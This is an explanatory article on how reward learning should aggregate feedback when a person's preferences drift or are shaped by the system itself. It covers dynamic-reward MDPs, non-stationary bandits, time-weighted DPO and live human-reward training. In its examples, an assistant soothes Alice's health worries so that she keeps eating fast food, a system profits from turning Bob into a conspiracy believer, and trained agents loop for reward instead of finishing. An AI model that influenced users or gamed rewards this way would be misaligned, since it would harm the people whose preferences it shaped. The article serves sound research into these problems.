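# Aggregating rewards over time when the evaluator's preferences change

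## The problem: a sum of rewards assumes an evaluator who stays the same

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Often the rewards stand for a person's judgments, and the total makes sense only if that person judges by the same standard throughout, which people often do not. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

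The assistant can serve the Alice who gave the first instruction by refusing, or the Alice who gave the second by placing the order. A developer who wants to maximise Alice's satisfaction over the year has to decide which of them should score the refusal. Carroll and colleagues then consider a harder case, in which the assistant has found during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and ends up content. The final Alice approves of everything the assistant did, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

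### Rewards, returns and learned scores

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat set to 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it.

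The sum also depends on the horizon, H, which is the number of steps whose rewards count, and on the discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If a cold room needs two steps to warm up, the rewards over a horizon of five are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the undiscounted return is 3. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or 2.20. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

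If a new tenant who likes 64°F moves in at the third step, the reward function still rewards 70°F, because its inputs include the temperature and the switch but not the occupant.

Summing rewards therefore means deciding both how to combine the numbers and whose numbers to use. Researchers have studied the first decision at length. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the discounted sum with the maximum, the minimum, the mean or a ratio of average to variability, and show that this can change the preferred policy even when the reward function stays the same. For example, rewards of 5, 5, 5 have a higher sum than 0, 0, 12 but a lower maximum. All of these variants still use a single reward function that doesn't change over time.

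*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a preference relation over histories, meaning complete records of what happened, and proves that a reward function with a discount can reproduce the relation if and only if it meets five axioms. The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. The relation must rank every pair of options and contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order, and for any option of middling value, some gamble between a better and a worse one must be exactly as good. The fifth axiom concerns delay and requires that putting the same step in front of two histories scale the difference between them by that step's discount factor. All five axioms apply to a single relation. If Alice in January and Alice in June rank the same histories differently, there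 are two relations, and the theorem applies to each separately. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent incomparable goals, so a designer also cannot use rewards to record the view that the two standpoints are not comparable.

For most of what people want from an assistant, nobody can write the reward function down, so developers learn it from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score r, so that the scores predict the choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model:

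P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A leads by one point, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Finally, the developers train the assistant to give answers that score highly. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, one prompt and one answer are a complete episode, so the horizon is a single step with no discounting. Training over conversations of many turns again involves summing rewards over multiple steps.

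This model's predicted choices depend only on differences in score, so adding 50 points to every score doesn't change them. This is harmless with one evaluator and a fixed horizon, because every policy's return rises by the same amount. But when two evaluators score different steps, adding 50 points to all of one evaluator's scores favours whichever policy has that evaluator score more steps, and we cannot tell from the choice data whether those points should be added.

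Lambert points out that reinforcement learning was developed for rewards that stay fixed for a given state and action, whereas human preferences drift all the time. They can shift even within a labelling session, as a person works through many examples that the training procedure treats as independent. Personalisation does not remove the assumption of fixed preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a personalised assistant takes the preferences it has currently inferred as its target, and so fails to allow for later changes in the user or in society.

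### A reward function for every cognitive state

Carroll and colleagues include the evaluator in the model. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has states S and actions A as before, and adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, is everything in the evaluator that affects how they score an action, including preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has a reward function R_θ. The transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and next cognitive state, given the current pair and the system's action, so an action can change the evaluator as well as the world.

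Each R_θ covers every possible step, including steps at which the person would be in some other cognitive state. Alice's first instruction could not be expressed otherwise, because while she is worried about her health, she has a view about what the assistant should do on an evening when she is no longer worried.

A rule for judging the system's behaviour is then a utility U(ξ), which assigns one number to a whole trajectory ξ of states, actions and cognitive states. The ordinary return becomes such a utility as soon as somebody says which θ goes into each term of

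R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

The evaluator of each step's reward could be the person as they are at that step, at the start, or at the end, or some mixture of these, and each choice gives a different objective.

The modeller partly decides what belongs in θ. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want the assistant to serve breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in the reward function, since one could treat hunger as a fact about the situation, and they say the same about someone who has merely learned something new about the world. In practice this distinction is hard to maintain, because they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method returns when applied to that person in their current cognitive state, and those methods work from behaviour. Such a method may infer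 from clicks that people want clickbait, from a weak chess player's moves that the player wants to lose, and from a doughnut eaten against an earlier resolution that the person prefers doughnuts. The Bradley-Terry model has a score and some randomness, but no term for a false belief, a craving or fatigue. A modeller can represent beliefs separately, but must then decide whether to score an action by what the person believes or by what they would believe if they were well informed, which is also a value judgment.

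In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons across several sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison was hard. Those who answered most consistently came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. This shift could reflect tiredness, which an AI system should ignore, or a considered view taking shape, which it should follow, and the choices alone don't show which.

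A change in θ can also represent one person replacing another, because the mathematics doesn't require all the scores to come from the same person. When a new tenant takes over the thermostat, θ changes just as it would if the old tenant's preferences had changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting θ stand for the combined preferences of a whole society, which change through culture and the succession of generations. Replacing a person is morally different from changing a person's preferences, though, because the earlier Alice plausibly has some claim on what happens to the later one, while a departed tenant has no claim on the temperature of somebody else's bedroom.

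### Two Bobs who disagree

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a minimal example, in which a system can show conspiracy content to a person named Bob. At each step, the system either shows the content or does nothing. If it shows the content, Bob is in the "influenced" state at the next step. If it does nothing, he is in his "natural" state. Nothing else changes. Bob scores the system's actions in each state as follows.

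| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob uses his own row to evaluate every step, regardless of the state he would be in at that step. So natural Bob does not want the content even at times when he would have become a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob wants it even at times when he would have stopped being one.

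If a policy shows the content at k of ten steps, Natural Bob's total is 10(10 − k) − 100k = 100 − 110k, and Influenced Bob's is 100k − 100(10 − k) = 200k − 1000.

| Steps with conspiracy content | Total by natural Bob's scores | Total by influenced Bob's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −1000 |
| 5 | −450 | 0 |
| 10 | −1000 | 1000 |

Each extra showing lowers the total by 110 points under natural Bob's evaluation and raises it by 200 under influenced Bob's. The only best policy for natural Bob is therefore never to show the content, while the only best policy for influenced Bob is to show it at every step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best as evaluated from every cognitive state the person could reach. A state counts as reachable if some policy leads to it with a probability above zero.

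Different scores alone do not make the best policy ambiguous. Suppose influenced Bob were so miserable that he scored every action −100. All policies would then tie for him, so natural Bob's favourite policy, never showing the content, would be optimal for both of them.

The ambiguity thus depends on numbers that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge they made up. They argue that a reward-learning method could plausibly return such numbers, since a man who despises conspiracy theories might well report that he would not want to see them even if he came to believe them, and perhaps especially then. That seems a fair defence of an example meant to prove that a conflict can occur, but the example is not evidence of how often conflicts occur.

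They also use the same four numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores being left alone 10 and a nudge −100, while energised Diana scores being left alone −100 and a nudge 100. Many people who side with natural Bob will side with energised Diana, at least tentatively. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike.

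### Drift and influence

Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist only if the system makes him one, whereas Alice, in the first version of her story, changes her mind by herself. Carroll and colleagues separate these two kinds of change by comparing each policy with the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the evaluator if the probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on) differ from those under the inaction policy. Drift is change that happens whatever the system does.

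If the system does nothing, Bob is certain to stay in his natural state, so a policy that shows him the content even once before the last step influences him. If he instead had a one-in-twenty chance at each step of picking up the same theories from a friend, that would be drift, and the system would influence him only by changing the odds. Lowering the odds would count as much as raising them, because a system also influences a person by preventing a change they would otherwise have gone through.

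Some drift in people's preferences is normal. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after each new experience they had planned. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the evaluator. Influence counts under this definition even if it is a side effect. The definition does not treat influence as bad, since a tutor or a therapy chatbot that influenced no one would be useless. When preferences drift, designers already have to ask whose evaluation should count. Influence complicates this question because the system's own actions help determine which evaluator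 will do the scoring. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly observes that when people form preferences while using a system, the system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it is meant to optimise.

### Putting the evaluator into the state

An obvious reply is to include θ in the state, since an MDP's state may contain anything. The enlarged state is then the pair (s, θ), one reward function covers every pair, and the problem is an ordinary MDP again.

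In Bob's case, the enlarged problem still needs a single reward for each of the four combinations of cognitive state and action. There are at least three ways to choose these rewards.

| Bob's state and the system's action | Scored by Bob as he is then | Scored by natural Bob throughout | Scored by influenced Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, does nothing | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Natural, shows content | −100 | −100 | 100 |
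| Influenced, does nothing | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced, shows content | 100 | −100 | 100 |

All three columns are well-formed reward functions on the enlarged state, but they lead to different choices. Never showing the content scores higher under the middle column. Always showing it scores higher under the last column, and also under the first for any horizon longer than two steps. The enlarged state allows all three reward functions but doesn't determine which one to use.

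Carroll and colleagues argue that giving each step the score of the person present at it, as in the first column, is one position among several, though some readers will find it the natural meaning of an MDP with θ in its state. A step begins in one cognitive state and ends in another, and this position uses the first without justification. If the enlarged MDP is instead meant to leave the choice open, it has the same gap as a DR-MDP, and its notation makes the gap harder to discuss because natural Bob's opinion of what happens to influenced Bob appears only if someone has already decided to use it.

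The reply is still partly right. Carroll and colleagues prove, with a short construction, that for any utility U(ξ) on a DR-MDP there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies.

1. Make each new state the full record of the run so far, with all past states, cognitive states and actions.
2. Let each transition append the latest action, state and cognitive state to the record.
3. Set the reward to zero at every step except the last, and at the last step pay out U(ξ) for the completed trajectory.

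The total reward of any run in the new MDP is then U(ξ), so every policy has the same expected score in both problems, and the same policies are optimal. Bowling and colleagues use a related method that rewards each step by how much it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty history.

Storing the full record makes the state large. Bob has two cognitive states, but with two actions per step there are 1,024 different records after ten steps. Some rules need much less memory. Scoring each step by the person present at that step requires only the current θ, and scoring every step by the initial person requires only storing θ₀.

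So a designer who has chosen a rule can always use standard algorithms, and changing preferences don't in themselves prevent the use of reinforcement learning. But the designer has to supply U(ξ) as an input to the construction. The theorem holds whether that utility favors natural Bob's preferences or influenced Bob's, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Estimating what someone wants, and deciding between selves

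When engineers hear that preferences change, they often propose giving more weight to recent feedback. That may be sensible, but it is part of a different task from aggregating rewards over time. The two are easy to confuse because their arithmetic is similar.

If a person whose taste hasn't changed rates the same film 6 one day and 8 the next, the average, 7, is a reasonable estimate of what they think of it. The two Bobs score showing conspiracy content at −100 and 100. The average is 0, which is wrong as an estimate because neither Bob thinks that. It could be defended only as a judgment that both Bobs deserve equal weight. That defence would need an argument about Bob's interests, which we couldn't get by measuring his opinions further.

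The benchmark built by Li and colleagues isolates the task of estimating a user's current preferences. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users whose preferences change after life events. One user likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without ever saying so. A model reads the history and must pick the reply that fits the user's current preference. Because the generator records every change, each of the 4,245 questions has a right answer. The best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and all 25 chose replies that fit the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong options. Better models and better data can reduce these errors. But the benchmark defines the reward by the user's present state, so it assumes that the present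 self is the one that should count.

Alice's assistant could score perfectly on it, knowing precisely what she wanted in January and what she wants now, and still not know whether to place the order. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that every reward function and all the dynamics are known, and the conflict between the Bobs remains.

Real cases mix the two tasks. When a participant in the kidney study reverses a choice, a designer has to work out whether the reversal is noise. Keswani and colleagues note that giving recent choices more weight suits a genuine change of mind, while methods that tolerate noisy labels suit a lapse of attention. If the change is genuine, they ask whether the system should align with the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or something else. More sessions with the participant would help the designer tell noise from real change,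 but they wouldn't settle how to respond to a real change unless the participant also had a view about which of their own judgments should prevail.

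## Drift: combining old and new feedback when the evaluator changes unprompted

A designer who has decided to serve the evaluator's current standard still has to work out what it is, mostly from past feedback. If the evaluator changes for reasons unrelated to the system, this is an estimation problem. Its simplest mathematical form is the non-stationary bandit, in which a learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds and sees only that option's reward, while the expected rewards change over time.

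### The cost of a moving target

Suppose an app sends a reader one article a day, on either politics or sport. For 50 days the reader enjoys a politics article with probability 0.8 and a sport article with probability 0.2. Then the probabilities swap for another 50 days. Always sending politics yields an expected 50 enjoyed articles, which is as good as any fixed choice, so the app's regret against the best fixed choice is zero. Sending the better topic each day would yield an expected 80. The shortfall of 30 is the app's dynamic regret, which is the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best expected reward available in that round and the expected reward of the option chosen.

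No learner can keep dynamic regret low if rewards can change without limit. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore limit the total change to a variation budget, V. They take the largest change in any option's expected reward between each pair of consecutive rounds, and the sum of these changes may not exceed V. The reader's swap adds 0.6 to this sum, and a gradual change of the same total size would add the same amount.

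They prove that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a factor that is logarithmic in K. The V^(1/3) T^(2/3) part comes from imagining an opponent who spends the budget as harmfully as possible:

1. The opponent divides the T rounds into blocks of Δ rounds and, at the start of each block, picks an option at random and makes it better than the others by ε.
2. Detecting a gap of ε takes roughly 1/ε² observations. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the block ends before the learner can reliably find the better option, so the learner loses about ε per round, or √Δ per block.
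3. There are T/Δ blocks, which makes the total loss about T/√Δ. Shorter blocks hurt the learner more.
4. Each new block uses about ε of the budget, so the opponent needs εT/Δ ≤ V. The shortest affordable block has a length of about (T/V)^(2/3), and putting this into T/√Δ gives V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With V = 1 and a thousand rounds, the blocks last 100 rounds and the loss is of order 100, or 0.1 points per round. Over a million rounds, the loss is of order 10,000, or 0.01 points per round. If rewards don't change, the loss is of order √T, which is about 32 over a thousand rounds and 1,000 over a million. If V grows in proportion to T, as it would for someone whose tastes change at a steady rate for life, the average loss per round never shrinks towards zero.

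Besbes and colleagues also simulated their algorithm with two options whose expected rewards followed sine waves. With the budget fixed, regret grew roughly as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67.

Part of this loss comes from checking options that used to be bad. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, show that any algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret when rewards are fixed must do very badly when they can change abruptly, with regret of order at least T/log T. Such an algorithm hardly ever retries an option that did poorly, so it misses when that option improves. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds that less noisy feedback reduces the loss from estimating rewards but not the loss from monitoring options that may improve while unobserved. So the news app has to keep sending the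 occasional sport article to someone who seems to dislike sport.

### Restarts, windows and fading weights

Besbes and colleagues' algorithm discards old feedback by resetting every option's weight to 1 at the start of each block. Within a block, the learner usually picks options in proportion to their weights, but sometimes picks one at random. It then raises the chosen option's weight according to the reward, with a larger increase if that option was unlikely to be picked.

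A sliding window discards old feedback more smoothly. The learner averages each option's rewards over the last W rounds, adds a bonus that is larger for options tried less often in that window, and picks the option with the highest total. As old trials of an option drop out of the window, its bonus rises until the learner tries it again.

Exponential forgetting keeps all the feedback but multiplies each reward by λ^age, where λ is a number slightly below 1:

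estimate = (sum of λ^age × reward) / (sum of λ^age)

Both λ and the discount factor γ produce weights that shrink geometrically, but λ reduces the influence of old evidence about what someone wants now, while γ reduces the importance of future rewards.

With λ = 0.99, the weights 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the effective number of labels is about 100. Suppose a person keeps rating the same kind of answer. Their ratings scatter around their real opinion with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that opinion rises by one point per thousand ratings.

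| λ | Effective labels | Average age of the evidence | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The staleness error is the average age times the drift per rating, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared noise and staleness errors. The estimate is too noisy if the memory is short, but reflects the person's preferences from a thousand ratings ago if it is long. If σ is the scatter and δ the drift per rating, the best effective number of labels is about (σ/2δ)^(2/3), which is 100 here and would be 25 if the drift were eight times as fast. The opponent's block length, (T/V)^(2/3), has the same exponent because V/T is the average drift per round.

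An average handles sudden changes less well than gradual ones. If the person's opinion drops overnight from 8 to 2, then with λ = 0.99 the estimate is still about 5 after 69 new ratings, although 5 was never their opinion. The old ratings' share of the total weight falls to a tenth only after about 230 new ratings.

Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that restarts, windows and exponential forgetting all achieve the best possible order of worst-case regret under a variation budget. The choice between them matters more when the changes have a known pattern. For rewards that change at most once, *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length gives the standard sliding-window algorithm the best achievable growth rate of regret. A window short enough to drop misleading evidence soon after the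 change also discards good evidence during the long stable periods.

### Drift in problems with states

An assistant's action usually changes the situation as well as earning a reward, so the bandit results need to be extended to MDPs. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) lets the reward function change arbitrarily at every step, while the transition rule stays fixed and known. The algorithm keeps weights over the actions in each state. After every step, it computes how well each action would do in the long run under the latest reward function if the current policy were followed afterwards, and shifts weight towards the better actions. Over T steps, the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

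However, that loss is measured against the best fixed policy, so the news app that always sends politics scores perfectly on it. The algorithm also needs the whole reward function after every step. A human evaluator would have to say how they would have scored every possible action in every possible situation. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transition rule changes too.

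Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, allow both rewards and transitions to change, with separate variation budgets B_r and B_p. They use the stricter standard of dynamic regret, which compares each step's reward with the best long-run average achievable if rewards and transitions stayed as they are at that step. Their regret bound grows as (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) T^(3/4), multiplied by factors for the size of the problem.

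A plain sliding window can fail badly here. For example, a robot might face two doors, the left one locked in the mornings and the right one in the afternoons. If it happens to try each door only when that door is locked, its pooled records suggest that neither door opens, although one always does. Cheung and colleagues construct a two-state problem of this kind and prove that the window's estimate can make a one-step journey appear to take as many steps as the window contains. Their remedy is to plan as if the transition probabilities could differ from the estimates by an extra margin, so that the learner keeps trying the doors.

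All these methods need a memory length suited to the speed of drift, which a designer rarely knows. Cheung and colleagues therefore run the algorithm in blocks and choose a window length for each block. A second learner makes this choice by treating the candidate lengths as options in a bandit problem and favouring those that have earned more reward. This achieves the same order of regret without the designer having to know either budget.

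### Down-weighting old comparisons in language models

Developers of language models often collect comparisons over a long period and then train on all of them together. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the starting model. If h is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, each comparison adds −log(1 / (1 + e^−h)) to the loss, so training increases h.

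Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each comparison's loss by λ^age and call the result non-stationary DPO. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The rate for standard methods is n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data with non-stationary DPO and four times as much with standard methods.

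The main experiments train Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model, on data spread over 100 time steps, then test whether it ranks pairs of answers by the preferences that apply at step 101. In one set of experiments, the labels first reflect US survey opinions, then gradually shift to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

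In another set of experiments, one automatic reward model supplies the labels up to a change point and a different one supplies them afterwards. The weighting's advantage grew as the change came later and reversed more of the labels, and it reached about 20 percentage points in the hardest cases across the experiments. The weighting helps after a late change because it gives the newer labels more influence. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the training data follows the new standard, but with λ = 0.95, the value used in this experiment, those 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight. When there was no drift, the weighting did not reduce accuracy.

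This is good evidence that the method works when drift exists and every label has a date. It is weaker evidence about real users, because Son and colleagues simulated all the drift by switching or blending sources. Switching from an American survey sample to a German one, for example, replaces the evaluators rather than changing their minds. In a further experiment, where the standard shifts from helpfulness to safety, they set λ with a formula that includes the date of the change, which a developer would have to estimate.

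Son and colleagues note that their method treats present preferences as the most important. The resulting model is fixed, so it will serve future users according to past preferences.

An assistant that keeps learning after deployment could avoid that last problem, but models from 2025 were poor at learning even fixed preferences. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of calendar clashes for ten office workers and had models choose which of five overlapping meetings each worker would attend. Over 104 clashes, GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 80% for random choice. Its error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first, despite feedback after every decision.

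The same researchers then trained an agent to keep a short written list of the user's apparent priorities and to revise it as decisions came in. Its error rate fell by 76% over the year. Because each simulated worker's priorities never changed, this result doesn't show whether the agent could track changing priorities. A written list is easy to revise, but the agent would still need to recognise when an entry was out of date. In *HorizonBench*, where simulated users' preferences do change, models favoured outdated preferences.

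### Pooling feedback without dates

Forgetting requires knowing when each label was given or, better, what state the person was in. The training data often contain neither. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include the annotator's identity and the date of the comparison, and the annotator's cognitive state also fits the definition.

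They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options compared equally often.

Suppose a person's taste in answers changes. They used to rank three styles A, B, C, from best to worst, and now rank them B, C, A. Of their comparisons, 60% date from before the change and 40% from after it.

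| Style | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of the comparisons between A and B favour A. Without C in the data, A comes first. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether the developers also collected comparisons with C, which the person did not rank first in either period. It also depends on how many labels each period produced. If someone gives a lot of feedback when irritated, the standard they apply when irritated will count for more, even though nobody decided that it should.

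Pooling also loses the strength of preferences. Suppose a daily check-in message mildly annoys a person in good spells, when they rate their day 8 with it and 9 without, but they rely on it in bad spells, when they rate their day 10 with it and 2 without. If 80% of the labels come from good spells, the average rating is 8.4 with the message and 7.6 without. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the message out, so the trained reward model scores it lower. The split would be the same if the message were barely useful in bad spells. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many it has.

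A developer can at least detect that standards have been mixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to output a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version of the model, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on data where annotators judged only helpfulness, and 77% where they judged only harmlessness. When the two datasets were combined without labels to distinguish them, the figure dropped to 53%.

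They also tried judging each answer by the low end of its spread. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time, but was slightly less accurate on helpfulness. Applied to one person's changing states, this caution would favour answers that the person would not strongly reject in any of those states. Favouring such answers is already a rule for settling disagreements between the states, so it needs a justification beyond better prediction.

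### When the system causes the change

The guarantees for tracking drift assume that the system's behavior does not affect how the evaluator changes. Cheung and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their model, in which rewards and transitions vary over time independently of the policy.

Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob breaks the assumption, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist only if the system shows him the content. Suppose we measure regret at each step using Bob's scores at that step. A system that never shows the content has no regret, since natural Bob prefers that it do nothing. A system that always shows it has a regret of 110 at the first step, because natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing the content at −100. It has none afterwards, because influenced Bob wants the content. Its average regret over a thousand steps is 0.11 per step, which is small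 given that a single wrong action adds at least 110.

Both systems track Bob almost perfectly by this measure, but it does not assess whether he should have been moved from one state to the other. A system that maximises the sum of his momentary scores may even get a higher total by moving him.

Forgetting old feedback also causes a problem when the system itself has changed the evaluator. Once Bob has changed, natural Bob's −100 is outdated evidence about what he enjoys, and with λ = 0.99 it loses nine tenths of its weight within 230 labels. If he had changed unprompted, discarding it would be a sound way to estimate his current taste. But the −100 is also his objection to what the system did to him, and it remains just as relevant even though the system has changed him so that he no longer objects.

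## The live trainer's signal: what human feedback measures and how far ahead to sum it

Adding up scores makes sense only if each score measures how good one step was, whether the designer keeps old feedback or discards it. Researchers have examined this assumption most directly in live training, where a person watches an agent act and presses one key to reward it or another to punish it. Much of this work predates today's language models and uses simple simulated tasks and small robots. It remains relevant because the trainers' standards often depended on what the agent had been doing, and agents that added up the trainers' rewards sometimes learned never to finish the task.

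### Acting on the next predicted reward

TAMER, a method from 2009, avoids adding anything up. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe its three parts:

1. People react late, so the program spreads each key press over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second.
2. From these labels it learns to predict the reward the trainer would give for each action in each situation.
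3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

This is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone suggest the usual remedy for drift, giving recent labels more weight, because the trainer's standard probably changes during a session.

With γ = 0, only the trainer looks ahead. If the trainer wants a robot to cross a room and rewards it only on arrival, the robot learns nothing about the first steps, so the trainer must reward each step in the right direction. A higher γ would let the trainer reward only the arrival and let the robot find the route. Even so, Knox and Stone found that nearly all earlier projects using human reward had a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers who program the rewards rarely go below 0.9. The one project with γ = 0.99 used steps of five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value.

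### Why an agent might never finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) suggests that this pattern arises because trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so over the whole session, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers had Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines in a game.

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door that it should go through. The trainer gives it 5 for going through, −0.5 for stepping back, and 1 for stepping forward again. Each round trip of stepping back and forward earns 0.5, and the robot can repeat it forever. The table compares this loop with going through the door, first when that ends the episode and then when it returns the robot to a starting point one step from the door.

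| γ | Stepping back and forward for ever | Going through, episode ends | Going through, robot returns to the start each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 5 | 31.1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 5 | 301 |
| 1 | unlimited | 5 | unlimited |

If the episode ends at the door, the loop is the better option when γ exceeds about 0.95. With γ = 1, the loop's total reward exceeds any finite reward for going through. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It is an example of the problem with adding a constant to every score, because when a trainer generally scores generously, policies with more scored steps get higher totals.

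They first tested the idea on the mountain car task, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took reward models learned from 19 trainers and had a new agent maximise each model's predictions under various discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.

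Those trainers had been teaching a TAMER agent, so their rewards may have suited γ = 0. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained a robot live in a 30-cell maze, with each person's robot using one of five discount factors. The shortest route took 19 moves, and a session ended after five arrivals or 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

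The trainers did adapt. With γ at 0.99 or above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the people who mostly punished still created a positive loop. A designer could make every reward negative so that the agent always hurries to finish, but this would include endings such as a crash.

### Sending the agent back to the start

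The problem arises because the robot stops receiving reward once it reaches the goal. In their later paper, Knox and Stone changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start and the task continued. The robot could then earn more reward after reaching the goal, as in the last column of the table. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also no longer changes which policy is best, because every policy has the same number of steps.

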